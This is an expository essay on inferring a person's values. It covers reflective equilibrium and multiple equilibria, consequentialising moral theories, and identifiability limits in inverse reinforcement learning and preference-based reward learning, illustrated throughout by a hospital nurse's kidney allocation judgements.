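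The models also differ in what a person can revise and in whether simpler theories have an advantage. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, Joan can take back any judgement, and the advantage of simple theories draws people with different judgements towards the same few theories. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, she can never change her judgement about a case once she has made it, and no principle counts as simpler than another.

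Baumgaertner and Lassiter made verdicts final so that each person would be sure to reach an equilibrium. They argue that if people cannot agree under such favourable conditions, real people will not do better. That doesn't follow, because final verdicts make it easier for one person to reach an equilibrium but harder for several people to agree, since they preserve accidents like Ana's, which a real person could correct. Joan probably falls between the two models, since she meets patients one at a time but can change her mind about them. An investigator can reduce the effect of order by showing Joan all her cases together at the end and inviting her to reconsider any of them.

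### Background theories

Two people who start from the same judgements may also disagree about other subjects. Suppose both accept the five judgements of case C. One believes that everyone has a claim to a life of normal length, which conflicts with "most years gained". The other believes that a person's age does not affect the strength of their claim, which conflicts with "youngest first". Beisbart and colleagues suggest treating such beliefs as a fixed background theory and excluding whatever contradicts it. Each person then has a single best state, but the two states contradict each other on four of the seven sentences.

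Lohse's *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (2024) simulated a political version of this problem, based on Rawls's idea that people with different doctrines could accept the same political principles. Its networks contained four general doctrines, twelve judgements about particular matters and one political conception. The starting commitments concerned only the particular matters, so any route to the political conception went through the doctrines.

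In 70,000 runs, people ended up accepting the political conception about 35% of the time on average. They never accepted it when it had no connection to any of the four doctrines or when all four contradicted it. When all four implied it, they accepted it in 74.5% of runs. Lohse used random arguments and treats the figures as a benchmark rather than a forecast for real societies. But the figures show that someone's judgements about particular matters may reveal little about their politics if we don't know which doctrines they have considered and what those doctrines imply.

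A background theory can also break a tie for a bad reason. Suppose Joan chooses "youngest first" in case C because she believes that everyone has a claim to a life of normal length. Her only reason for believing this is her judgement that the 20-year-old should go before the 50-year-old. That judgement already supported "youngest first" directly, so it is now counted twice, which is enough to break the tie.

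Daniels's demand that background theories rest on separate judgements rules this out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, D. W. Haslett objected that people could get round the demand by holding some judgements back from the principles and using them for the background theory instead. Knight replied that a judgement that supports the principles still supports them even if the person sets it aside. We can apply Daniels's demand to Joan by asking whether she would still believe that people have a claim to a normal lifespan if she changed her mind about the 20-year-old. If she would, perhaps because of what she thinks about schools and pensions, her belief is a further reason for "youngest first".

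An independent theory can decide between two rival equilibria only if it conflicts with one and not the other, and it doesn't help if each rival has independent support. For example, Joan may believe that people have a claim to a normal lifespan and also believe, on separate grounds, that a year of life matters as much at 70 as at 30. She then has to choose between these background theories before she can choose between the rules, and that choice may be just as close.

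### Whether several equilibria make the method too weak

Critics argue that a method with so many possible results cannot justify any of them. Haslett pointed out that one person's judgements and principles may fit together in several ways. Daniel Bonevac argued that the result can depend on the order in which a person adjusts them. Kelly and McGrath accept for the sake of argument that each person reaches a single equilibrium, but object that people with different starting points will still reach different ones. On this view, a good method should lead careful inquirers to agree over time.

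Rawls's view of the method as a kind of psychology suggests one reply. If the aim is to describe Joan, two equilibria are not a problem, because if she is torn, the description should reflect that. But this reply gives us no way to tell whether she is torn or hasn't thought about the conflict yet.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon suggests that when our equilibrium differs from someone else's, we should find out whether we started from different judgements, revised them differently or considered different principles. At each point of difference, we should ask whether we made the better decision or should now change our minds. If both sets of decisions still seem sound, he says, we should conclude that both views are justified. He regards this as pluralism and not relativism, because the claim that two views are equally justified can be as objective as the claim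 that one is better.

Freivogel also favours pluralism, and cites Catherine Elgin and Tanja Rechnitzer as philosophers who accept it. Michael DePaul expects wide reflection to leave a small number of significantly different moral views. The fall from 870 starting points to 22 end states fits that expectation, at least in very small networks.

Pluralism answers the critics' question about justification better than ours, because even if "most years gained" and "youngest first" are both justified for Joan, we still don't know which she would choose. Scanlon's advice is more useful, although he meant it for comparing one person's equilibrium with another's. We can trace Joan's two possible equilibria back to where they separate, and ask whether she would rather change her mind about the 60-year-old or about the 20-year-old. If she gives a firm answer, we can use it to choose between the two systems.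 If she cannot choose, we should tell the hospital that her judgements support both systems rather than pick one for her.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people would agree more often if they talked to each other, and give the example of courts, where judges follow earlier decisions. If Joan followed her committee's precedents, she and her colleagues might well come to agree. That would satisfy a critic who wants agreement, but it would make her own values harder to identify, because her verdicts would partly reflect what the committee had already decided.

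### Idealised versions of a person

Asking Joan to choose assumes that her choice would not depend on how she prepared for it. Some philosophers would instead ask what an idealised Joan, with better information and more time to think, would choose. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that this does not remove the problem, because there are many ways to idealise a person and they may lead to different choices.

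Suppose one improved version of Joan has spent ten years caring for dying children, and another has spent ten years studying how long patients survive. Both have reflected carefully and know more than Joan does now. The first favours the youngest patient, and the second favours the one who would gain the most years of life.

To decide which of the two improved Joans to trust, we need a standard for good idealisation, and they may disagree about that too. We could take the standard from the present Joan's opinion about how she ought to reflect, but she may be less sure of that opinion than of her judgements about patients, and it is unclear why it should overrule them. Carlsmith concludes that people cannot always aim to approximate the self they would become under ideal conditions, and that they have to create themselves, often by choosing here and now.

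The best answer is to improve the person in small steps instead of searching for one ideal self. Joan would already welcome some changes, such as correcting a misread chart, getting a night's sleep or hearing the other side of an argument. After each change, the slightly better-informed Joan decides what to do next, so nobody has to compare all the possible Joans from a neutral position. Many early steps also lead to the same result in any order. If she favours a patient only because she misread a chart, every version of her who has read it correctly will drop the preference.

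The answer gets weaker as the number of steps grows. Joan could reach either of the two improved versions through small changes, approving each one, and the two versions would still disagree. So Carlsmith's argument holds for a long enough course of reflection, and there may be no fact about which values are really hers.

The hospital can ask what Joan would accept after an afternoon studying the survival figures and the best arguments for each rule, rather than what she would value after ten years. It can check the answer by giving her that afternoon. Freivogel makes a similar proposal for the formal model: report each equilibrium together with the starting commitments, arguments and weights that produced it. If we describe Joan's values this way, "youngest first, after hearing from the children's ward" and "most years gained, after studying the survival figures" can both be true of her.

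## Value systems that agree on every verdict for different reasons

Suppose Joan has finished reflecting, and we know her verdict on every act in every situation. We still might not know her reasons. Philosophers have devised methods for turning one moral theory into another that gives the same verdicts but explains differently what makes acts right.

### Duties rewritten as consequences

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is. People who believe in duties disagree, because they think breaking a promise can be wrong even when it does some good. In 1993 Jamie Dreier pointed out that a consequentialist can still reach the same verdicts by counting the features of an act that the theory of duties treats as relevant as part of the outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, the consequentialist counts a broken promise as a bad part of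 the outcome. Douglas Portmore later claimed that every remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts.

Philosophers call this procedure consequentialising. Baumann (2025), in *Going Algorithmic*, divides it into two steps.

The first step is to widen the meaning of "consequence". A lie may cause a quarrel, but it does not cause the fact that someone has lied. Dreier calls that fact a constitutive consequence, because telling the lie is enough to make it true. The outcome of an act is then everything that would be true if the person performed it, including the act itself.

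An example shows why a second step is necessary. P has made one promise and R has made two. R can keep both of his if P breaks hers, but he will break both if she keeps it. Many theories of duty require P to keep her promise regardless of R's. But if each kept promise is worth one point, the consequentialist copy requires her to break it, because that yields two points instead of one.

We could try making P's promise worth three points, so that keeping it wins by three to two. But R may face the same choice from the other side, where breaking his two promises would let P keep hers. The copy would now require him to break them, again by three to two, although he too has a duty to keep his word. Other numbers won't help, because P and R are choosing between the same two outcomes and have opposite duties:

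| Outcome | What P must do | What R must do |
|---|---|---|
| P keeps her promise and R breaks both of his | bring it about | avoid it |
| P breaks her promise and R keeps both of his | avoid it | bring it about |

A single ranking would have to put each outcome above the other, so the second step is to give each person a separate ranking. The outcome in which P keeps her promise is better relative to P, and the one in which R keeps his is better relative to R. An outcome can be better relative to P without being better for P, who may lose money by keeping her word. Each person's ranking may also have to change over time, since many theories of duty forbid P to break one promise today even to stop herself from breaking two next year.

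Mark Schroeder objects that he understands "good" and "good for" but not "good relative to". Dreier replies, as Baumann reports in *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, that chess players use the idea all the time. A player who calls a move good does not expect the opponent to welcome it, and need not think that winning will make anyone happier. The example makes the phrase intelligible, but the rules of chess determine what counts as winning for each side, whereas P's ranking is determined only by the duties it was meant to replace.

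The reverse procedure, deontologising, turns a consequentialist theory into a theory of duties. Benjamin Sachs suggests writing a list of dos and don'ts, one for each verdict. Shelly Kagan dismissed a similar list as a shopping list, and such a list does lack the generality we expect of a moral theory. Baumann would shorten the list by using general duties that can outweigh each other, then add a principle to explain those duties.

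Portmore shows how to add a Kantian principle to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total welfare. Kant held that we must treat people as ends in themselves and never merely as means. Someone combining the two can insist that we treat people as ends exactly when we give equal consideration to everyone's interest in maximising total welfare. This works only with principles that are very open to interpretation. Baumann notes that a principle of benefiting God's chosen people would not work, because utilitarianism sometimes requires them to suffer for the sake of others.

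### Which properties matter, and how they compare

These procedures change a theory's reasons but keep its verdicts, so it helps to write the two down separately, as Dietrich and List (2017) do in *What Matters and How it Matters*. A context K is a situation in which someone has to choose, and [K] is the set of options available in it. Right(K) is the set of options in [K] that the theory permits. Knowing Right(K) for every K gives us all of the theory's verdicts but doesn't tell us its reasons for them.

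The reasons have two parts:

- N(K) is the set of properties that matter in context K.
- A ranking compares sets of properties. We write S ⊵ S′ if the set S outweighs S′ or ties with it.

Let N(x, K) be the properties that option x has in context K and that matter there. The theory's verdicts are then:

Right(K) = {x in [K] : N(x, K) ⊵ N(y, K) for every y in [K]}

In other words, an option is permissible if its relevant properties outweigh or tie with those of every available option.

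An option's properties can depend on what else is available, as in Amartya Sen's example of a polite guest who never takes the biggest slice of cake. Offered a big, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take the medium or the small one. Offered only the medium and the small, the guest must take the small one. No single ranking of the slices produces both verdicts, because the medium slice would have to tie with the small one in the first case and rank below it in the second. But both verdicts follow if the only property that matters is being the biggest slice on offer, and slices without that property rank above the one that has it.

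Campbell Brown has argued that consequentialising has limits, because no ranking of outcomes can reproduce verdicts that violate certain formal constraints. Dietrich and List agree, and give the example of a polite guest who avoids taking the biggest slice. We can avoid the problem by treating "a medium slice when there is a bigger one" and "a medium slice when there isn't" as different outcomes, but Dietrich and List consider such redescriptions uninformative.

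Their representation theorem states when a set of verdicts can come from reasons of this form. We must first decide which properties are admissible, meaning that they are candidates for mattering at all. Let Q(x, K) be the set of admissible properties that x has in K. The verdicts have a representation if and only if the following holds for every context K and every x in [K]:

If for every y in [K] there is a context K′, with x′ in Right(K′) and y′ in [K′], such that Q(x′, K′) = Q(x, K) and Q(y′, K′) = Q(y, K), then x is in Right(K).

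Two options count as alike if they have the same admissible properties. The condition requires the theory to permit x in K if, for every option y available in K, the theory permits an option like x in some context where an option like y is also available.

If size is the only admissible property, the polite guest violates this condition. The guest may take the medium slice when all three are available, so the condition requires that the guest may also take it when only the medium and small slices are available. But the guest may not, because the medium slice is then the biggest. If being the biggest on offer is also an admissible property, the medium slice has different properties in the two cases, and the guest no longer violates the condition.

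If every property is admissible, every set of verdicts satisfies the condition. Each option x in a context K has the property of being x in K, which nothing else has. We can let only such properties matter, and rank {being x in K} at least as high as {being y in K} exactly when the theory permits x in K and y is available there. This method reproduces any set of verdicts, even a random one, but explains none of them. It also gives no guidance in a new context, because the ranking does not yet cover the properties of the options there.

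We can exclude this trivial representation by fixing the admissible properties in advance. Suppose we admit only deception, harm and promise-breaking for the nurses' code. If Joan permits an act on Monday and on Tuesday forbids one with the same admitted properties and the same alternatives, no representation fits her verdicts. Either she has made a mistake or something else matters to her, such as the patient's age. But we cannot determine from her verdicts which properties to admit, just as we could not use them to rule out "mixed" as a basic moral term.

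Fixing the properties may still leave more than one representation. Dietrich and List give the example of egoism, the theory that people should pursue their own welfare. Two versions of it agree about every act but differ on what matters. On one, what matters depends on who is choosing, so Joan's welfare matters when Joan chooses and her colleague's matters when the colleague chooses. On the other, the same thing always matters, namely the chooser's welfare.

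Dietrich and List prove that a theory in which different properties matter in different contexts can always be replaced by one that gives the same verdicts and in which the same properties matter everywhere. So a person who thinks that what matters varies between cultures could agree about every act with someone who believes in one universal morality that takes local customs into account.

### Different theories or different wording

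Baumann argues that moral theories with the same verdicts and different reasons are a genuine case of underdetermination, and compares them to scientific theories, as Dietrich and List had already done. Two scientific theories can predict the same observations but disagree about the causes, and two moral theories can agree about which acts are wrong but disagree about what makes them wrong. The theory of duties implies that P's breaking her promise is wrong because she gave her word, whatever the outcome is worth, while its consequentialist copy implies that it is wrong because it leads to a worse outcome.

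Jennie Louise thinks that consequentialising puts all of us under a "consequentialist umbrella". Brown compares this to hiring someone to paint a red house blue, who instead builds a blue replica and leaves the original red. In Brown's view, a consequentialism that could copy every other theory would be empty. Baumann replies that both Louise and Brown treat a moral theory as only a device for producing verdicts. Portmore adds that if restating a theory in consequentialist terms were enough to make its supporters consequentialists, restating theories in Kantian terms would make us all Kantians as well.

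Dreier's own view, which is harder to dismiss, is that the original theory and its copy are notational variants, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. He argues that calling an outcome good means little more than that we should choose it. So if two theories give the same answers about what to choose, calling some outcomes good adds no further difference between them.

Baumann answers with an example that Andrew Schroeder takes from Frances Kamm. Kamm thinks there are things we may not do to people, even to prevent more acts of the same kind, because people are inviolable. A consequentialist copy of her view matches its verdicts by treating violations as bad, but Kamm rejects that as the reason for those verdicts. Inviolability is a status that people have whatever anyone does to them, so no act can bring about more or less of it.

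*Skeptical Repercussions*, another chapter of Baumann's book, compares Dreier's view with an argument by the philosopher W. V. Quine. If we swapped the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physics textbook, the new version would seem to contradict the original, but only the meanings of the words would differ. Baumann thinks this works because "electron" gets its meaning from physical theory. But people have some idea of a good outcome before they adopt any moral theory, so a dispute about good outcomes can be real.

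Dreier seems right about the copy that ranks outcomes relative to P. It is hard to name a belief that someone who accepted that ranking would hold and someone who accepted P's duties would not. He seems wrong about the two advisers. Both give the kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life, one because it does the most good and the other because the rule is fair. They would recognise these as different concerns even if they never disagreed about a patient.

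Critics can also accept that the copies are distinct theories but deny that they are serious rivals. Robert Nozick called a similar move gimmicky in 1974, and Paul Hurley describes the ranking of outcomes in such a theory as an "explanatory fifth wheel". Baumann replies that someone could arrive at the same theory without copying. Portmore, for instance, recommends seeking reflective equilibrium between our ranking of outcomes and our judgements about acts. This reply may give us reason to consider whether the theory is true, but we should not ascribe it to Joan merely because somebody could have reached it.

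The objection that such agreement is contrived also fails when no theory was built to copy another's verdicts. In *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit argued that the best versions of three long-established moral theories lead to the same principles. The Kantian version is to follow principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will, the contractualist version is to follow principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and the consequentialist version is to follow principles whose universal acceptance would make things go best. Many philosophers dispute parts of the argument, but if it succeeds, the three theories agree on every verdict and still disagree about why acts are right.

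### Whether we can know which reasons are correct

Baumann adapts a sceptical argument from the philosophy of science:

1. Even our best moral theories have rivals with the same verdicts.
2. Some of these rivals are equally believable.
3. If two rival theories are equally believable, we should withhold belief from both.

It follows that we should not believe even our best moral theories.

The obvious objection to the second premise is that theories have merits apart from their verdicts. Consequentialists can say that it is never wrong to do what has the best outcome, which many people find compelling. Defenders of duties can say that they need not treat one's own broken promises as far worse than other people's. Baumann doubts that anyone knows how to weigh these merits against each other. Baumann also thinks the sceptic has an easier task in ethics than in science. A theory in biology or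 chemistry covers one field, so a sceptic about science has to find ties in many fields. A moral theory is supposed to cover almost all of morality, so a single tie between the best theories would be enough.

We might instead reject the third premise and hold that one theory is true even if we can never find out which, just as the number of stars is odd or even whether or not anyone can count them. In an earlier article, Baumann replies that our position in space and the limits of our instruments explain our ignorance about the stars, but nothing similar would explain why people could never discover what makes everyday acts wrong.

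In the same article, Baumann denies that agreement between rival theories makes their verdicts more credible. At most one of the rivals is true, and Baumann argues that support from a false theory should not count. This argument is right about copies, which are designed to agree, but less convincing about Parfit's three theories, since a theory can be wrong about why acts are right and still be a good guide to which acts are right.

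Like Brandt's objection to reflective equilibrium, the sceptical argument is about the truth, not about what Joan believes. Besides her verdicts, we could have other evidence of her reasons.

### When the difference matters in practice

If two systems agree about every possible act, as Portmore intends, no choice will depend on which one Joan holds. But we only ever have her verdicts on some acts, and systems that agree on those may disagree about others.

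Joan's two advisers, for example, have agreed about every patient so far, none of whom affected how long other people live. The hospital now has to choose between two patients, one who would gain twelve years of life and a surgeon who would gain ten. Nobody else in the region can perform the surgeon's operation, which would give other people thirty more years in total. The adviser who wants to do the most good counts forty years against twelve and chooses the surgeon. The adviser who wants to be fair considers only the two patients' own prospects and chooses the one who would gain twelve years.

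Adding an option can distinguish two systems in the same way. In an example Dietrich and List take from Larry Temkin and Alex Voorhoeve, we can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. The total benefits are 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 respectively. One system always favours the largest total. Another does so unless that choice would be disrespectful, and it counts treating slight impairments as disrespectful when we could save someone's life.

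If we cannot cure the terminal illness, treating the slight impairments is right under both systems. If we can, this is still right under the system based only on totals, but under the other it becomes right to treat the considerable impairments. Treating them produces a larger total than the cure and is not disrespectful in Dietrich and List's example. So being able to cure the illness changes which of the other two options is right under the second system, even though the cure is not the right option.

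How a copy of a moral theory was made also affects whether it agrees with the original on new cases. A consequentialist copy includes every property the original treats as relevant, so it should give the same verdict on a new case. A list of duties written to match a consequentialist theory's past verdicts may give a different verdict or none. Baumann mentions a future decision about how to treat a conscious artificial intelligence. The consequentialist theory could still evaluate the outcomes, but the list might have no duty that applies.

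Two value systems that agree can also start to disagree when people change their minds about the facts. Baumann compares an egalitarian, who values equality in itself, with someone who values only the total good but thinks that further benefits add much less to that total when they go to people who are already well off. Both may favour the same equal distribution. Suppose the second view rests on a belief about how much people gain from extra money. If research showed that the rich gain as much as the poor, the second person would lose their reason for favouring equality, but the egalitarian would still have theirs.

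The form of a theory can matter when Joan is uncertain which theory is right. A consequentialist can copy an absolute ban on murder only by giving an infinitely negative value to any outcome that includes a murder. If Joan gives this theory a probability of 1% and multiplies values by probabilities, murder remains infinitely bad and the theory overrides every rival with finite values. A theory that simply forbids murder has no number for her to multiply, so she would have to account for it another way. Baumann rejects splitting one's belief between the main traditions in percentages, but anyone who does split it has to decide which version of the ban to include.

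Joan may also have to explain her decision to the patient who does not get the kidney. Both advisers could tell him that the other patient would gain more years. If he asks why that should decide it, one would point to the total benefit and the other to a rule that would have given him the best prospects before anyone knew who would be ill. He might accept one explanation and reject the other.

### Asking for reasons as well as verdicts

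We could ask Joan for her reasons, which Rawls's later account treats as evidence. In Dietrich and List's terms, Joan's verdicts show us Right(K), and her reasons are evidence about N(K), the properties that matter to her. If she says she wants to save as many years of life as possible, whoever lives them, we can predict she will choose the surgeon. Her reasons might even distinguish between two systems that agree about every possible act, which her verdicts cannot do.

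But the reasons Joan gives may not be the ones that led to her verdict. Participants in Hall and colleagues' experiment argued for answers they had never given. If moral principles work like a grammar, as Mikhail proposes, people may also follow rules they cannot state. We should therefore test a stated reason against a new verdict. If Joan says she wants to save as many years of life as possible but passes over the surgeon, her reason was at best incomplete.

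An accurate reason can still fit several systems. Suppose Joan says that a nurse acted wrongly because "she gave her word". Any of Parfit's three theories could include a principle against breaking promises, and a consequentialist copy would count the broken promise as part of the outcome. If we ask why promises matter, she may say that breaking one shows disrespect. By Dreier's method, a consequentialist can count the disrespect as a bad part of the outcome too. Most people will run out of answers after a few questions like this. Joan may have no view about what ultimately makes acts wrong, and we should not invent one for her by choosing the theory that sounds most like her.

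It may be more useful to ask Joan which outcomes are better. Suppose she says that P must keep a promise even though R will then break two. We can ask her whether it would be worse for P to break one promise or for R to break two. If she says that two broken promises are worse but that P must still keep the promise, she does not seem to judge acts by their outcomes. A consequentialiser could reply that Joan is ranking the outcomes from a neutral standpoint, and that the copy needs only the ranking relative to P. But Christopher Woodard objects that the values such copies require are very hard to believe when considered on their own. If Joan would not accept them either, we have little reason to say that the copy describes her values, even if it matches all her verdicts.

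## What choices and comparisons reveal about a reward function

So far, Joan has told us her judgements and sometimes her reasons, but a machine often has less information. Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that uses someone's actions, or which of two things they prefer, to infer what they want. A reward function represents what they want by giving a number to each step an agent takes. Joan's might give 10 to a transplant that works and 0 to one that fails. A system that only copied Joan would have nothing to copy in a situation she had never faced, but a system with her reward function could calculate which action would earn the most reward.

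The data are usually demonstrations or pairwise comparisons. In a demonstration, the system records a person carrying out a task. In a pairwise comparison, a person looks at two recordings and picks the better one. The system then searches for a reward function that would explain the data. Researchers call learning from demonstrations inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward.

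*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given pattern of behaviour is the best possible. These always include a reward of zero for everything, because every behaviour then does equally well (The Gradient, *Learning from humans*). Ng and Russell therefore looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the most. That excludes the zero function, but the data don't establish that the person's actual values favour the observed behaviour by the widest margin.

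### Reward functions that no amount of data can separate

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what would remain uncertain if we had unlimited data. They treat each source of data as a function f that turns a reward function into data. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no amount of data from that source can separate R₁ from R₂, so the two belong to the same class. Three ways of changing a reward function account for much of what these classes contain:

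- **Positive scaling:** R₂ = c × R₁, where c is any positive number.
- **Potential shaping:** R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Φ gives any number we like to each state, except that it gives 0 to states where the task has ended.
- **Redistribution over next states:** E[R₂(s, a, s′)] = E[R₁(s, a, s′)] for every s and a, where E is the average over next states, weighted by their probabilities.

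Potential shaping is the least obvious of the three. Suppose Joan's reward function gives 0 for testing a patient and 10 for the transplant that follows. With γ = 0.9, the total is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Now let Φ be 5 for a patient who has had the test and 0 for everyone else. The new reward is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 for the test and 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 for the transplant, so the total is still 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. If the patient goes home after the test instead, the original total is 0. The new function gives −5 for going home, so its total is also 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0. Under the new function, Joan seems to value tests for their own sake, while under the original she values them only as a means to a transplant, but she would make the same choices under both.

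What we can detect depends on the data. Many algorithms assume people pick an option with probability proportional to e^(β × value), where a higher β means more reliable choices. The table gives Skalse and colleagues' main results for unlimited data and a known β. In it, a trajectory is a record of states and actions from the start of a task.

| Data | Detects scaling? | Detects potential shaping? | Detects redistribution? |
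|---|---|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | no | no | no |
| Noisy choices of actions | yes | no | no |
| Comparisons of gambles between whole trajectories | no | only if Φ differs between starting states | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | yes | only if Φ differs between starting states | yes |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of trajectories | yes | yes | yes |

None of these sources reveals the reward for a step that cannot happen.

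Noise in Joan's choices makes them more informative. If she always picked the better of two options, we would learn only their order. If she picks it 73% of the time and β is 1, we can calculate that its reward is higher by 1. But this calculation requires the exact formula for the noise, and Skalse and colleagues warn that other kinds of noise may not reveal the size of a preference at all.

### The same choices until the odds change

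Suppose Joan can offer a patient a transplant or keep him on dialysis, and his body has a 50% chance of accepting the kidney. Here are three reward functions she might have:

| What Joan values | Body accepts | Body rejects | Dialysis | Transplant, 50% chance | Transplant, 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a good outcome | 10 | 0 | 4 | 5 | **3** |
| giving him a chance | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | **5** |
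| a bad outcome | 0 | 10 | 4 | 5 | **7** |

The last two columns give the average reward for a transplant. At 50%, it is 5 under all three functions, which is better than 4 for dialysis, so Joan offers the transplant whichever function she has. The functions differ only by redistribution over next states, so noisy choices don't distinguish them either. If β is 1, she offers the transplant 73% of the time under each.

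For a patient with a 30% chance, a Joan who values good outcomes would choose dialysis, and the other two Joans would still choose the transplant. If we could see how often she chose each, we could now tell all three apart, because she would offer the transplant 27%, 73% or 95% of the time, depending on which Joan she is. We could also have told them apart without a second patient by asking whether she would rather see the kidney accepted or rejected.

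Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever the odds differ between two environments, a reward function that fits perfectly in the first can have any average in the second. For example, rewards of −232.5 for acceptance and 242.5 for rejection still average 5 when the chance of acceptance is 50%, but average 100 when it is 30%.

This ambiguity is harmless if every patient Joan will ever see has a 50% chance. Skalse and colleagues give a general criterion. Let g be what we want to calculate from the reward function, such as the best behaviour in a particular hospital. The ambiguity is harmless if g(R₁) = g(R₂) whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), because every reward function in a class then serves the purpose equally well.

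Many kinds of data pass this test when we want to find the best behaviour in the environment where we collected them. Comparisons that show only an order can fail it. Suppose Joan ranks acceptance above dialysis and dialysis above rejection. Rewards of 10, 4 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 6 and 0. If the transplant has a 50% chance of acceptance, its expected reward is 5, which is better than dialysis under the first set and worse under the second.

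The standard is much harder to meet if we want to know what Joan values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the wrong reward function can be good enough for a system built to imitate someone, but not for one built to understand them. A hospital can plan its operations without knowing whether Joan values tests in themselves, but that is part of what we want to find out.

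### Watching someone in several environments

Letting rewards depend only on the current state and action might avoid redistribution, but potential shaping would remain. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that one expert's behaviour in one environment identifies such rewards only up to shaping, however rich the data. For these rewards, the shaping term includes an average over next states, so it also changes with the odds of reaching each one.

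A second environment can remove much of this ambiguity. In Joan's case, let x be the reward for acceptance and y the reward for rejection, and suppose we know that dialysis is worth 4. From her noisy choices at 50%, we can infer that 0.5x + 0.5y = 5. If she values good outcomes, we can infer from her choices at 30% that 0.3x + 0.7y = 3. Only x = 10 and y = 0 satisfy both equations.

Earlier work showed that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments can be enough to infer a reward function. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to collect. They first try each available environment in turn, then repeatedly choose the one they expect to reduce the remaining uncertainty most. They prove that the resulting loss shrinks roughly in inverse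 proportion to the number of demonstrations.

They tested the method on simulated experts, some of them in a set of 100 random mazes. With 20 demonstrations, a version that skipped the first phase did as well as a method that took the mazes in turn and used 100. This version often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In such a maze, the expert has nothing to gain and moves at random, which reveals that all the squares within reach are equally good. The advantage disappeared when all the environments revealed the same information.

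Villin and colleagues also prove that if a new environment depends on a part of the reward function that none of the available environments reveals, more demonstrations in the available ones cannot remove the error. Someone who had only watched Joan with patients at 50% would be in this position. The guarantees also assume that the expert chooses according to a known formula. They still hold, with an extra error, if the expert departs from it, but real people may depart from it a long way.

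*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares kinds of feedback as well as environments. With only five pieces of feedback, demonstrations ruled out the most reward functions, because each demonstration implies that the behaviour shown is at least as good as every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out more than demonstrations did, because they can rank any two trajectories, including two bad ones. Even unlimited feedback of every kind in one environment left some ambiguity if another environment allowed trajectories that differed in new ways.

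Their algorithm picks the environments first and then the feedback. The rewards it taught led to the best possible behaviour in simple grid worlds that it had not used for teaching. Feedback chosen at random did worse with the same budget. But the algorithm needs a teacher who already knows the true reward function. It could help Joan convey values she is sure of, but we couldn't use it to choose which questions to ask her when we don't know her values.

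### What people are comparing

Comparisons also depend on how people judge the options. Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry blood samples to the laboratory. A reward of −1 per step makes it hurry, and a reward of +1 per step makes it wander for as long as it can. We show people ten-step clips, none of which includes the end of a journey. Every clip totals −10 under the first function and +10 under the second. If people judge clips by their total reward, they will have no preference between any two clips under either function.

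The table's strong result for parts of trajectories avoids this problem because it allows clips of any length, including empty ones. Comparing a single step with an empty clip would show whether that step is good or bad.

Most people would probably prefer a clip of the robot heading for the laboratory to one of it going the wrong way. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) explains such preferences by regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best available. In one of its examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and the second shows the car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward, because the crash comes after it ends, but the second has less regret.

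Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. Comparisons based on total reward may fail to do this, for instance if they contain no noise. The regret model also predicted people's comparisons better than the total-reward model in a grid-world task. However, the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in tasks they know little about.

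The two models can give different results when luck is involved. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins has a high total reward, but buying the ticket was still a mistake. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how we ask. If Joan sees a transplant fail when it had a 90% chance of success, she may say that the decision was right or that the result was terrible. An investigator who mistakes one kind of answer for the other will infer the wrong values.

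*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies the opposite approach of getting people to compare clips in the way the algorithm assumes. This may be sensible when the aim is a well-behaved robot, but it is riskier when we want to discover someone's values, because we may teach them the answers we meant to learn from them.

Comparisons have two further limits. They reveal only differences in reward, and *ResponseRank* (2025) adds that we can meaningfully compare only things that similar comparisons connect. If Joan compares only patients with patients and nurses' lies with nurses' lies, we can't work out how she would weigh a lie against a patient's life.

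Comparisons alone also can't separate how good something is on average from how much opinions of it vary, according to *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). The paper's solution is to add two absolute standards. For example, suppose the standards are 0 and 2, and ratings follow a bell curve. If 84% of people rate an answer above 0 and 50% rate it above 2, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is about 2.

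### If the person may be irrational

All of these methods assume a rule connecting what people want with what they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what we can infer without one. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns R into behaviour, including any biases and mistakes. A pair fits the person if p(R) = π, where π is what the person would do in each situation.

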